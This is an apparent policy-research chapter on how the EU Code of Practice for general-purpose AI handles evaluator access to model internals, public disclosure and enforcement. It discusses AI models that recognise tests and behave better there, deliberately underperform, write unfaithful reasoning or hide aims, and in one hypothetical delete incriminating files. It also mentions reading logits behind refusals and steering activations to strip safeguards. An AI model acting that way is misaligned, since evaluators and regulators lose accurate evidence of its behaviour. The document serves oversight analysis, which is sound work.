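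*The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, explains that European product safety law normally relies on technical standards to spell out such duties. Standards take years to develop, so Article 56 provided for a code of practice covering Articles 53 and 55, due by 2 May 2025.

The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the group on transparency and copyright. The other three groups dealt only with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the one on technical mitigation. The AI Office required the chairs to have no financial interests in the industry.

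An opening consultation drew 427 submissions. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, and participants had until 28 November to comment (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). They sent 354 submissions. The second draft followed on 19 December and drew 336 more. The third draft was published on 11 March 2025, and comments closed on 30 March. By then about 1,000 stakeholders were taking part (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025).

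The companies that would have to follow the Code also had their own workshops. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records one on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, later argued that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process" and had lobbied to weaken the Code. The timetable gives the first claim some support, because in March 2025 the chairs were still planning additional workshops for civil society and for companies that build on general-purpose models. But unequal access does not show that a company's request caused any particular change.

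### Access to internals, draft by draft

The first draft contained little detail. It would have required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. Commenters on all sides then asked the chairs what made an outside assessor adequate.

The next version, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), dealt directly with access to model internals. Measure 10.9 committed signatories to "working towards" giving more evaluators, inside and outside the company, "grey- and white-box access". Grey-box access lets evaluators see more than a model's outputs, but not everything. Signatories could weigh the benefits of access against the risk to the model's security.

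The stated purpose of this access was elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full capabilities so that a test does not underestimate them. Measure 10.4 cited access to logits as an example of an elicitation technique. Suppose an evaluator asks a model a multiple-choice question about making a pathogen more dangerous, and the model refuses to answer. It gives the first word of its refusal a logit of 7 and the options A to D logits of 2, 4, 1 and 1. The written answer shows only the refusal, but if the evaluator converts the four options' logits into probabilities, B receives 81%. If the correct option receives the highest probability on many such questions, the model can identify the correct answers, and someone who removed its safeguards could probably get them.

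The safety team needs to assess more than what a model can do. The Sonnet 4.5 researchers wanted to know whether the model would still behave well if it did not recognise a test. Measure 10.4 would have addressed a small part of this problem by requiring signatories to try to minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms in an evaluation.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) defined grey-box and white-box access. Grey-box access allows a partial understanding of a model's inner workings. White-box access includes the model's weights (its learned parameters) and activations, and the drafters thought it gives "clear insights into how the model works". That view is too optimistic, because researchers who work with sparse autoencoders have full access to the activations and still struggle to interpret them.

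| Point | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Grey- and white-box access | Signatories work towards giving it to more evaluators | Signatories give it where necessary, case by case, at the lowest sufficient level |
| Logits | An example of an elicitation technique | Part of the access evaluators receive, as necessary |
| Chain of thought | Not mentioned in the measures on elicitation and access | Part of the access evaluators receive, as necessary |
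| Lack of explainability | A source of risk to consider | A potential source of risk |
| Examples of safety mitigations | Six, none involving interpretability | Seven, none involving interpretability |
| Outside researchers after release | "Secure and non-restrictive access" to deployed models | Access through a programming interface is enough |

The third draft's "lowest level of access sufficient" looks weaker than the second draft's "more" access, but it was a firmer commitment. The second draft was so vague that a signatory could have given nobody white-box access and still said it was working towards doing so. The third draft would have required signatories to provide such access wherever a rigorous evaluation needed it, and to record what access evaluators had received in the Model Report, the safety report they give the AI Office for each model. An official could then have asked why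 the team assessing a risk of sabotage had only read the model's answers. However, the signatory would have been the first to judge what access was necessary.

The third draft also gave evaluators a stronger reason to examine a model's internals. Elicitation now had to "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluation", and the glossary's examples of deception included a model that detects an evaluation and then underperforms. The draft listed a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated among the possible sources of systemic risk.

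A less conspicuous change was to the definition of state-of-the-art evaluation methods. The second draft defined them as those that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators. The third draft replaced this with a reasonable industry consensus, for example in industry standards, or confirmation by the AI Office. A survey of safety researchers could therefore no longer have brought white-box audits into the Code by itself. Many white-box tools later did poorly on *AuditBench*, so it is unclear whether such a survey would have favoured them.

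Both drafts treated lack of explainability as a possible source of systemic risk, alongside factors such as the number of users and the ease of removing safeguards. Every large language model lacks explainability, so this factor can't help a developer tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Neither draft paired it with a remedy. The mitigations suggested in both included filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and training a model to refuse certain requests. Probes that monitor activations, such as those Google DeepMind later described for detecting misuse of Gemini, fit none of these descriptions, though the lists were open-ended and a signatory could still have used them. Both lists also included "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", which no developer could give for a frontier language model.

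The drafters also moved away from the loan applicant's concerns. The second draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, and gave automated decision systems as an example. The third draft listed non-discrimination only among risks for potential consideration. The drafters explained that other parts of the AI Act, the GDPR and other laws were better suited to some of the risks they had removed from the main list. This left unfair decisions about individuals largely to the laws that CK and the applicant rely on, while the drafters concentrated on cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

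The final version, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), followed on 10 July 2025. It explicitly mentions activations and reasoning traces.

### The arguments over evaluators

Microsoft sent the German economics ministry two papers objecting to wide access for evaluators. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, sent on 10 February 2025, it complained that outside evaluators would be able to request "non-restrictive" access to models, along with time, engineering support and computing power. It argued that companies were still working out how to give selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. It preferred outside research, responsible disclosure of flaws, and bug bounties, which reward people for reporting problems.

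In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, sent on 8 April, Microsoft asked the drafters to replace the "emphasis on white- or grey-box access" with more flexible ways of working with outside experts. It also wanted outside assessment to be voluntary, arguing that the science of evaluation was young, that few outsiders were qualified, and that compulsory assessments would use up limited resources without a clear benefit. Recital 114 of the AI Act allows testing to be internal or external, as appropriate.

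Microsoft had a good legal argument against compulsory outside assessment, but it does not justify dropping white-box access, because the measure also covered the developer's own evaluators. A shortage of qualified outsiders is no reason to deny a company's own staff access to the model's activations. Bug bounties are a poor substitute for white-box access because participants usually see only outputs. They may find a bad answer, but they can't tell whether the good answers depend on the model recognising that it is being tested.

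The security concern is more serious. Someone who obtains a model's parameters can copy the model and train its safeguards away. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) addressed this concern in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, in the same month as the third draft. They argued that outside evaluators need to examine a model's internals to uncover latent risks and check that it meets regulatory standards. They also discussed technical safeguards for remote evaluations that would protect both the evaluators and the developer's data. With such safeguards, evaluators could run their analyses on the developer's computers and take away only the results, without holding a copy of the parameters.

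Twelve associations from Europe's digital sector called the third draft of the Code an encouraging but insufficient step and found its reporting duties too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, defended rules for the models themselves. She compared the models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of separately certifying every car that contains one. The comparison supports testing the model, but it does not settle how much of the model's internal workings an evaluator should examine.

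The drafters' short published explanations are the best evidence of why the wording changed. In the second draft, the drafters reported that providers feared outside assessment would become a system of official pre-approval, while other stakeholders strongly urged mandatory testing before release. They therefore required outside assessors only in certain cases, such as when a provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market.

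The drafters wrote in the third draft that stakeholders had objected to the words "non-restrictive access", and that they had therefore clarified that a programming interface was enough. Such an interface would have given outside researchers outputs, including outputs from model versions without some of the safeguards, but no guaranteed access to activations. The drafters did not name the stakeholders. Microsoft had made this objection in a paper, but the paper reached the ministry almost four weeks after the deadline for comments and does not show whether the company had also written to the drafters in time.

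On white-box access, the drafters said only that they had tried to make it "even more explicit" that signatories should give greater access where strictly necessary, with suitable security. They did not say who had asked for this. Microsoft asked them to drop the emphasis on such access only after the third draft, so its request cannot have caused the change between the second and third drafts.

### What the public would see

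The third draft required signatories to publish less than the second. Under the second draft, they had to publish their safety frameworks and Model Reports, with sensitive parts removed, or equivalent documents. Under the third, they had to publish information about systemic risks only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks", and a summary of the Model Report was enough. The drafters said they made the change to align the Code better with the AI Act, although they acknowledged that publication was already common in the industry.

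They had a point about the law, because Article 55 doesn't require developers to publish evaluations. But a signatory could easily conclude that it didn't need to publish, since the AI Office would receive the unredacted report anyway. If a developer found inside its model what Anthropic found in Sonnet 4.5, the regulator might learn of it, but the outside researchers best placed to challenge the interpretation might not.

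Microsoft wanted less disclosure even to the regulator. In both papers, it objected to documenting how a model's architecture differs from standard designs, because this could reveal trade secrets. Dun & Bradstreet had used the same defence against CK, but an authority or a court could still see the material. The defence is even weaker against the AI Office, because the documentation is intended for it and Article 78 of the AI Act requires it to keep the information confidential.

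## What the final Code of Practice asks about model internals

A text search of the forty-page final Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* finds no instance of "interpretability". "Explainability" occurs once, in a list of possible sources of systemic risk. "Activations" and "gradients" each occur once, in a sentence about what evaluators may need to see. The term "white-box access", which the third draft defined, no longer appears.

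These counts prove little by themselves, because a rule can require a method without naming it. A signatory's obligations depend on the wording around each mention. "Signatories will" introduces a commitment, and "as appropriate" qualifies one. "E.g." and "such as" introduce examples, which a signatory can usually skip if it meets the commitment another way. The provisions closest to a model's internals therefore differ considerably in how strongly they bind signatories.

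| Provision | Subject | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.3 | Lack of explainability | A possible source of risk to consider |
| Measure 3.2 | State-of-the-art evaluations | Commitment; the methods are examples |
| Appendix 3.1 and glossary | Valid test results | Commitment; legible reasoning traces are an example of how to show validity |
| Appendix 3.2 | Reducing deception during tests | Commitment; the techniques are examples |
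| Appendix 3.4 | Evaluators' access to activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought | Qualified commitment |
| Appendix 3.5 | The same access for outside evaluators | Qualified commitment, with two exemptions |
| Measure 3.5 | Outside evaluators' access to chains of thought after release | Commitment, with one exemption |
| Measure 3.5 | The company's own monitoring of hidden chains of thought | Example that signatories must take into account |
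| Measure 5.1 | Unfaithful or opaque reasoning | Examples of problems that mitigations can address |
| Measure 7.5 | Reporting that a model's reasoning has become harder to read | Example |

### Explainability as a source of risk

Signatories must assess four risks for every model: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for further systemic risks and work out where each might come from. Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources, from the ability to control physical systems to the number of users. One is a lack of "appropriate model explainability or transparency".

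As in the drafts, nothing else in the Code requires a company to make its model more explainable. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Under this definition, a model lacks appropriate explainability only if the company needs more explainability for its risk assessment than the model already has.

The inclusion of loss of control matters far more for safety interpretability. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Appendix 1.4 lists misalignment, deception and resistance to having goals changed among its possible causes, and safety researchers look for these dispositions inside models. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, no company's own safety framework comprehensively covered all four risks at the time, and Meta's left out loss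 of control.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the list a compromise that is largely limited to traditional AI safety concerns and barely mentions fundamental rights. Discriminatory bias is another of the 37 sources, but the chapter applies to models, not to the systems that banks build on them.

### What evaluators may see

Appendix 3.4 contains the only reference to activations. It requires signatories to give their evaluation teams adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and chains of thought. Teams also receive the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

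Under the glossary, access is "appropriate" when it is suitable and necessary for assessing the risk, so it is not at the company's discretion. Whatever follows the word "including" counts as a minimum. If a team needs activations for its evaluation, a signatory that withholds them to save money breaks its commitment.

But the company also decides which evaluations to run, and access only has to be adequate for those. If every planned test consists of prompts and answers, no one needs access to the model's activations. Appendix 3.4 therefore gives companies no reason to choose interpretability, though it supports its use once they have chosen it.

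Not all of this access serves interpretability. Evaluators can use gradients to search automatically for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and logits to detect information that a model has learned but refuses to output. Activations have few uses apart from probes, autoencoders and steering, so the word "activations" is the main evidence that the drafters meant to make room for interpretability.

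The security risks of deeper access give a company some reason for caution, and the Code requires it to take them into account. But the same sentence of the Code also requires the company to protect the evaluations with suitable security measures. A company that refused access without first considering options such as an analysis on its own computers would have a weak case.

Teams also get relevant training data where appropriate, along with computing power, engineering support and time. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. These provisions could give evaluators much of what helped the winning teams in the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran. The suggested qualifications, such as a PhD or three years' work experience, relate to the risk under study, and nobody on the team has to know how to analyse activations.

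Appendix 3.5 extends the same standard of access to independent outside evaluators. A signatory can go without outside evaluation if it searches properly and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A post on the AI Futures blog describes the Code as requiring outside evaluation of every frontier model, which is nearly right but leaves out this exception.

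The other exemption covers a "similarly safe or safer model". The company compares its new model with one that it has already assessed or that was on the market before the Code. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The official PDF lists architecture among the differences to consider. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial web edition by one of the vice-chairs, omits architecture but refers readers to the PDF as the authoritative text.

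The word "known" gives companies a reason not to examine their models' internals. Two models can have the same benchmark scores even though one picked up a hidden aim in training. A company that examines its model's activations might discover such an aim and lose the exemption, while one that never looks has nothing to report. The exemption also requires that there be no other reasonable grounds to suspect a higher risk, but a company that hasn't looked will have fewer such grounds.

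### Tests that a model may recognise

Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what effects it has. They must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The chapter gives eight examples of methods:

- question-and-answer sets;
- set tasks;
- benchmarks;
- red-teaming and other adversarial testing;
- studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous;
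- model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a bad trait;
- simulations;
- substitute tests for classified material.

The Code lists eight methods of model evaluation, and interpretability is not among them. Model organisms come closest, because researchers use them to test whether white-box methods work, but a company can also study a model organism through prompts alone. The list is open, so a company may add interpretability. An official would still find it hard to fault a company that ran all eight well without adding it.

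Appendix 3.2 keeps the third draft's requirement to minimise the risk of deception during tests, and companies must use state-of-the-art techniques to do so. The glossary's example of deception is still a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, apparently behaved better partly because it recognised tests. The definition probably covers this too, because it includes any behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs. A developer who sees a misbehaviour rate of 0% in tests will believe something false if the rate in real use is higher.

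The Code suggests giving the model more computing time or better tools, adapting the software around it, fine-tuning it and varying the prompts. None of these techniques involves reading activations. The standard may be higher for a company that publishes its model's parameters, because signatories must at least match the techniques of people who might misuse the model. Anyone who downloads the parameters can try to steer the model's activations so that it stops refusing harmful requests, so the company would have to try this too, although it could do so without understanding much about the model.

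The better argument for examining a model's internals comes from Appendix 3.1, which requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning their results should be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test.

Suppose a model goes through 100 test scenarios without misbehaving. If the scenarios were a fair sample of real use, the company could be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 3%, because at that rate 100 clean results in a row would happen less than 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). Now suppose the model's output in 80 of the scenarios included a comment that it seemed to be in a test. Only the other 20 might show how the model behaves when it does not detect a test, and 20 clean results can only rule out rates above about 14% with the same confidence (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.049).

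Even 14% is optimistic, because the model may have recognised some of the other 20 scenarios as tests without mentioning it. Adding more scenarios would lower the figure but would not settle whether the model had recognised them as tests. Anthropic's steering experiment addressed this problem more directly by suppressing the model's recognition of tests across all the scenarios.

The glossary suggests less demanding ways to show external validity, such as documenting the test environment, its variety and how it differs from the real world. These are only examples, and the company commits to ensuring validity itself, so documentation may not be enough if a model identifies most of its tests as tests. The company could still respond with more realistic scenarios or records of real use, neither of which requires access to activations.

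### What a model writes while it reasons

Evaluations must also have internal validity, meaning that their results are accurate within the test itself. The glossary suggests many ways to show this, including large samples, repeated runs and reasoning traces that are "representative of the model's 'inner workings'" and legible to evaluators.

The technique consists of reading what the model writes, although the phrase "inner workings" suggests interpretability. The word "representative" is more demanding and is the closest the chapter comes to a standard of faithfulness, though it appears in an example within a definition. A company that relies on traces to show internal validity should have some evidence that the traces reflect what the model computed.

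A company can gather that evidence from outside the model, without measuring activations. For example, it could run the hint test that Yanda Chen and colleagues used. If the model's reasoning traces usually left out the hints it had followed, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did, the company could hardly call those traces representative.

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be appropriate and robust against attack. Its examples include removing training data that might teach a model to write unfaithful reasoning, and a group of "emerging" mitigations, which covers techniques for transparency into reasoning and for stopping a model from subverting its other safeguards. A probe that detects deception from a model's activations would fit in this group. However, the monitoring that the measure explicitly mentions is of the model's inputs and outputs.

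Measure 5.1 of the Code requires "appropriate" mitigations and gives eight examples, but leaves the choice to the company. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) is right that the company chooses, but inaccurately says that the Code requires state-of-the-art mitigations without describing which.

Under Measure 7.5, the company must inform the AI Office of developments that materially change the risk landscape. The examples include novel architectures with materially better capabilities or efficiency, and a chain of thought that has become harder for humans to read. If a company trained a model to do more of its reasoning in activations and less in words, it should report that. It would have to do so promptly, because a company acting in good faith may submit its full Model Report up to 15 business days late only if it sends an interim report that already contains this information.

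Measure 3.5 requires companies to keep monitoring a model after release and to take eleven example methods into account. The last is monitoring aspects of the model that outsiders cannot see. Activations fit that description, but the Code gives hidden chains of thought as its example.

The same measure requires companies to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with both versions' chains of thought where available. Access through an API can be enough. The measure does not mention activations, and the omission looks deliberate because Appendix 3.4 lists activations and chains of thought side by side.

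An outside evaluator who suspects that a released model is concealing something can therefore read its reasoning but has no right to check that reasoning against the model's internals. If she finds a problem, the company can normally delay publication of her findings by no more than 30 business days. Companies don't have to provide this access for models that are similarly safe to an earlier one, and anyone can examine the internals of a model with public parameters without the company's permission.

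### Complying without analysing activations

Suppose a company without an interpretability team wants to release a frontier model in Europe. To assess the risk of loss of control, it writes scenarios in which the model sabotages research or copies itself to another computer. It also defines measurable risk tiers, which Measure 4.1 requires it to base on capabilities and allows it to base on propensities as well.

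The company then tests the model in simulations, with good tools and plenty of computing time, and fine-tunes a copy to counter deliberate underperformance. It runs some scenarios with a line identifying them as tests and some without, and compares the results with records of real use of earlier models. It reads the reasoning traces and uses hints to check how faithful they are. Its own team and an outside evaluator receive chains of thought, logits and a version without safeguards, and the company explains in the Model Report that none of the planned tests required activations. Finally, it adds a safety margin in case the tests missed something.

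It could probably do all this and comply with the chapter. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach from the outside. The paper sorted 19 public benchmarks into the Code's four specified risks, including loss of control, and scored 18 models under varied prompts and simulated conditions of use. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when it used the worst case instead of the average. The dashboard is meant to inform the public and does not assess legal compliance, but it illustrates how naturally the four risks can be treated as matters of behaviour.

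The company's justification for releasing the model is its weak point. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, including the conditions under which the argument would fail. If the model recognises most of its tests, the company has to explain why good results are still meaningful evidence of safety. It could widen its safety margin or release the model only to selected customers. It does not have to quantify the remaining risk, because Measure 3.4 accepts estimates such as "moderate".

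### How interpretability could become required

The argument that the Code nevertheless moved policy is about what happens as methods improve. The AI Futures post points out that the Code sets a moving standard, because evaluations and several other practices must be "at least state-of-the-art". The post hopes for a ratchet, in which the EU can hold every frontier company to an improvement that one of them has made. Applied to model internals, the argument goes like this:

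1. Signatories must assess loss of control, including the risk that a model deceives its evaluators.
2. Their evaluations of that risk must be at least state of the art.
3. If white-box methods come to detect hidden aims that other methods miss, an evaluation without them will no longer be state of the art.
4. Evaluators will then need activations, so access to them will be "necessary" and therefore "appropriate" under Appendix 3.4.

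The Code would not need to change, and companies could not wait for their next model. Measure 7.6 lists a material improvement in evaluation methods among the grounds for updating the Model Report of a model already on the market, and companies must in any case generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

The glossary supports this argument more strongly than the AI Futures post does. The post takes "state of the art" to mean roughly as good as the practices of other companies. The glossary calls that "best practice", which it defines as what providers of such models accept as best. It defines the state of the art as the "forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", which goes beyond best practice. Under the third draft, companies could have kept white-box audits out of the standard for some time by not agreeing on them, but the final definition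 does not depend on their agreement.

A recital adds that signatories will often need to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. Talking to a model cannot conclusively rule out that it has a hidden aim.

The third step is the problem. Orgad and colleagues consider it largely unsolved whether interpretability can support credible claims that a model has no dangerous mechanisms, even when anyone can download the model. In *AuditBench*, the most successful method for finding hidden behaviour required no access to internals. A company could cite that result to argue that its behavioural tests are at the forefront of research, and the argument would have some merit for the models in that study.

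The forefront of research also includes many methods that do not work yet, so the definition cannot oblige a company to use all of them. The company must use evaluations of that standard, and more than one kind may qualify. Another recital recognises alternative means that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. The AI Act itself, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools". The Sonnet 4.5 researchers adjusted the strength of their steering by hand, which is far from a standardised protocol.

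The definition of "appropriate" causes a similar difficulty because it includes best practice as well as the state of the art. Where a provision requires only appropriate measures, a company may be able to comply by doing no more than its competitors do. It is also hard to argue that access to activations is necessary as long as behavioural tests work as well as white-box ones.

On a rival reading, the Code has always been about behaviour. In *The EU is asking for feedback on frontier AI regulation*, a LessWrong discussion of the third draft, one participant complained that the draft never mentioned interpretability. Another, whose organisation had supported the Code, replied that it was meant to be based on outcomes, and that it could not prescribe interpretability, and probably should not, because the techniques were not good enough. The discussion also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's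 chief executive, who thought it too early to mandate interpretability inspections because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

Much in the final text fits this reading, including the example evaluations, the capability tiers and the benchmarks for similarly safe models. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the chapter as outlining "concrete state-of-the-art practices". A company could infer that the listed practices are the state of the art.

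The behavioural reading correctly describes what the Code requires of most companies today. But it does not rule out a future requirement to examine model internals, because the drafters tied the standard to the forefront of research, which can move beyond the examples listed in July 2025. The chapter does not limit evaluations to outputs, and its reference to activations would be odd if it did. The objection that interpretability methods are too weak to prescribe would also no longer apply if they became strong enough.

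For the third step to be true, several teams would have to show that white-box methods find concealed aims that the best behavioural tests miss, in models trained to hide them. White-box checks could be required sooner for models that recognise when they are being tested. White-box work on such models has already provided evidence that conversation alone did not, and a company that reports perfect behaviour from one without any white-box check would struggle to show external validity. The AI Office would still have to explain why more realistic tests were not good enough.

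The company first judges what the state of the art is, and the AI Office can then disagree. Signatories must keep a record of why they rely on a particular state-of-the-art method and provide it on request, but they need not do the same for methods they decided against. According to the chapter's objectives, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, although CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes signatories as enjoying a "presumption of conformity".

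The drafters expected the AI Office to help define the standard over time. Under the recitals, signatories must read the chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs asked the Office to keep issuing guidance "in light of new developments" and suggested reviewing the Code regularly, for instance every two years. They also warned that nobody at the Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development, and proposed a unit to do it, without which the Office could miss changes in the state of the art.

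A company that disagreed with the guidance would have room to argue for a different reading. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, says that many of the most consequential provisions on general-purpose AI allow more than one reasonable interpretation.

### What the AI Office learns and what the public learns

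A ratchet works only if someone can see what each company does. The Code mainly lets the AI Office see this, through the Model Report.

| Subject | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Full report, without redactions unless national security law requires them | Summary, only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks |
| Test results | All results relevant to understanding the risks, with methods and scoring | High-level description |
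| Examples of the model's behaviour | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more on request | None required |
| Evaluators' access | Description of what inside and outside teams received | None required |
| Reasons for release | Detailed justification, safety margins and conditions that would undermine it | None required |
| Safety mitigations | Full description, including limitations | High-level description |
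| Similarly safe model | Report still required | No summary required |

Suppose a company repeats the Sonnet 4.5 experiment and finds that its new model misbehaves in 8% of scenarios when researchers suppress its recognition of tests. The result is clearly relevant to understanding the risk of loss of control, so the Model Report must include it and explain how the researchers obtained it. The company must also include the record of a single scenario, such as the deletion of incriminating files, if that record materially affects understanding of the risk. The public summary could reduce this to a sentence about strong results in alignment tests and some remaining uncertainty. Anthropic published far more than that about Sonnet 4.5, but the Code would not have required it to.

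The AI Office can tell from the description of the evaluators' access if a company has done no white-box work. It can also compare that description with other companies' reports and ask why one company gave its evaluators access to activations and another did not. Readers of the public summaries might not be able to tell whether the evaluators examined the model's internals and found nothing or did not examine them.

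Amodei had favoured requiring companies to disclose publicly how they use interpretability to test models before release, rather than requiring them to use it. He wanted companies to learn from one another and the public to see which ones were behaving responsibly. The Model Report provides much of this information to the regulator but not to competitors or the public, and CSET criticises the chapter for limiting public scrutiny in this way.

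Findings can become public in one other way, through outside evaluators. The Model Report must include any available reports from these evaluators, who decide whether to publish their findings, within the limits of their confidentiality agreements. An evaluator who had access to activations before release could therefore publish what she found in them, if her contract allowed it.

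## Signature, compliance and enforcement since August 2025

Signing the Code was voluntary, and most of the large Western developers signed. Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Google also signed, but warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. A year later, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Anthropic. It no longer listed some earlier signatories, such as Accexible, which had still been on its list in April 2026.

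The number of signatories is weak evidence about safety, because the Safety and Security chapter matters only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. The best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not among the signatories.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). In a statement reproduced in Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*, xAI said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an over-reach. For the inspection of models, xAI's partial signature has the same effect as a full one, because everything in the Code about activations and evaluators is in the chapter it signed.

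Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. According to Euronews, it argued that the Code restricts innovation. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. He did not name a particular measure, but outside evaluation, which the Act leaves optional, would be a fair example of one that goes beyond the Act.

### What a signature changes

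The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, so a signatory can point to its adherence. A company that has not signed must show by other means that it meets Articles 53 and 55. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that such a company compare its measures with the Code and explain the gaps, so Meta, which has not signed, may still have to answer questions about the Code.

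Refusing to sign the Code has one advantage for a company that wants to avoid white-box work. Article 55 refers to the state of the art without the Code's definition of it as the forefront of research. Meta could argue that the phrase means whatever leading companies normally do, and a court might agree.

Signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *Article 101* (European Commission) partly supports the expectation of smaller fines. It requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, but does not state that they must reduce it. A company that broke a promise to give its evaluators proper access might not get much credit for having made it.

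Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission also accepted that signatories would need time to implement some measures.

### Four powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models, mostly through the AI Office.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
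|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documentation and further information | The further information must be necessary to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts | It consults the AI Board and either lacks sufficient information under Article 91 or is investigating systemic risk |
| 93 | Request compliance measures or risk mitigation, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The request must be necessary and appropriate; mitigation requires serious concern arising from an evaluation |
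| 101 | Impose a fine | The company acted intentionally or negligently, and had a chance to respond |

The Commission's power to request information under Article 91 is the easiest to use. The AI Office could use it to learn that a company's evaluators never looked at a model's activations, but not to obtain findings that nobody had made. An incomplete or misleading answer can itself lead to a fine.

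Fines can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For smaller companies the maximum is €15 million, which would be 15% of turnover for a company with €100 million.

Article 93 of the AI Act has a gap that matters for interpretability. It lets the European Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and legal representatives, but it omits Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate models. If a company's evaluations are too weak, the Commission can fine it for infringing Article 55, but cannot clearly use Article 93 to order better ones. The Commission could evaluate the model itself and then request mitigation, or it could accept an offer from the company to reduce the risk,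 for example by monitoring activations, and make that offer binding.

### Whether access reaches parameters and activations

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission may request access to a model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API normally provides outputs and perhaps logits, and source code does not contain the model's learned parameters, so neither would be enough for a probe or a steering experiment. "Further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to include the parameters, though a company could have contested that reading.

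It would now find that difficult. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of access. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access may include source code, model weights, hosting infrastructure, and the ability "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". It may also include every level of access the company gives its own employees.

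The regulation does not mention activations or define "system state". A natural reading of the phrase includes activations, since they are the network's state while it processes a prompt. On that reading, "inspect" covers probes and sparse autoencoders, and "modify" covers steering. A company could argue for a less natural reading, in which the phrase means the model's surroundings, such as its standing instructions and the files an agent can open. The disagreement has little practical effect, because anyone with the weights and the code can run the model and record or change its activations.

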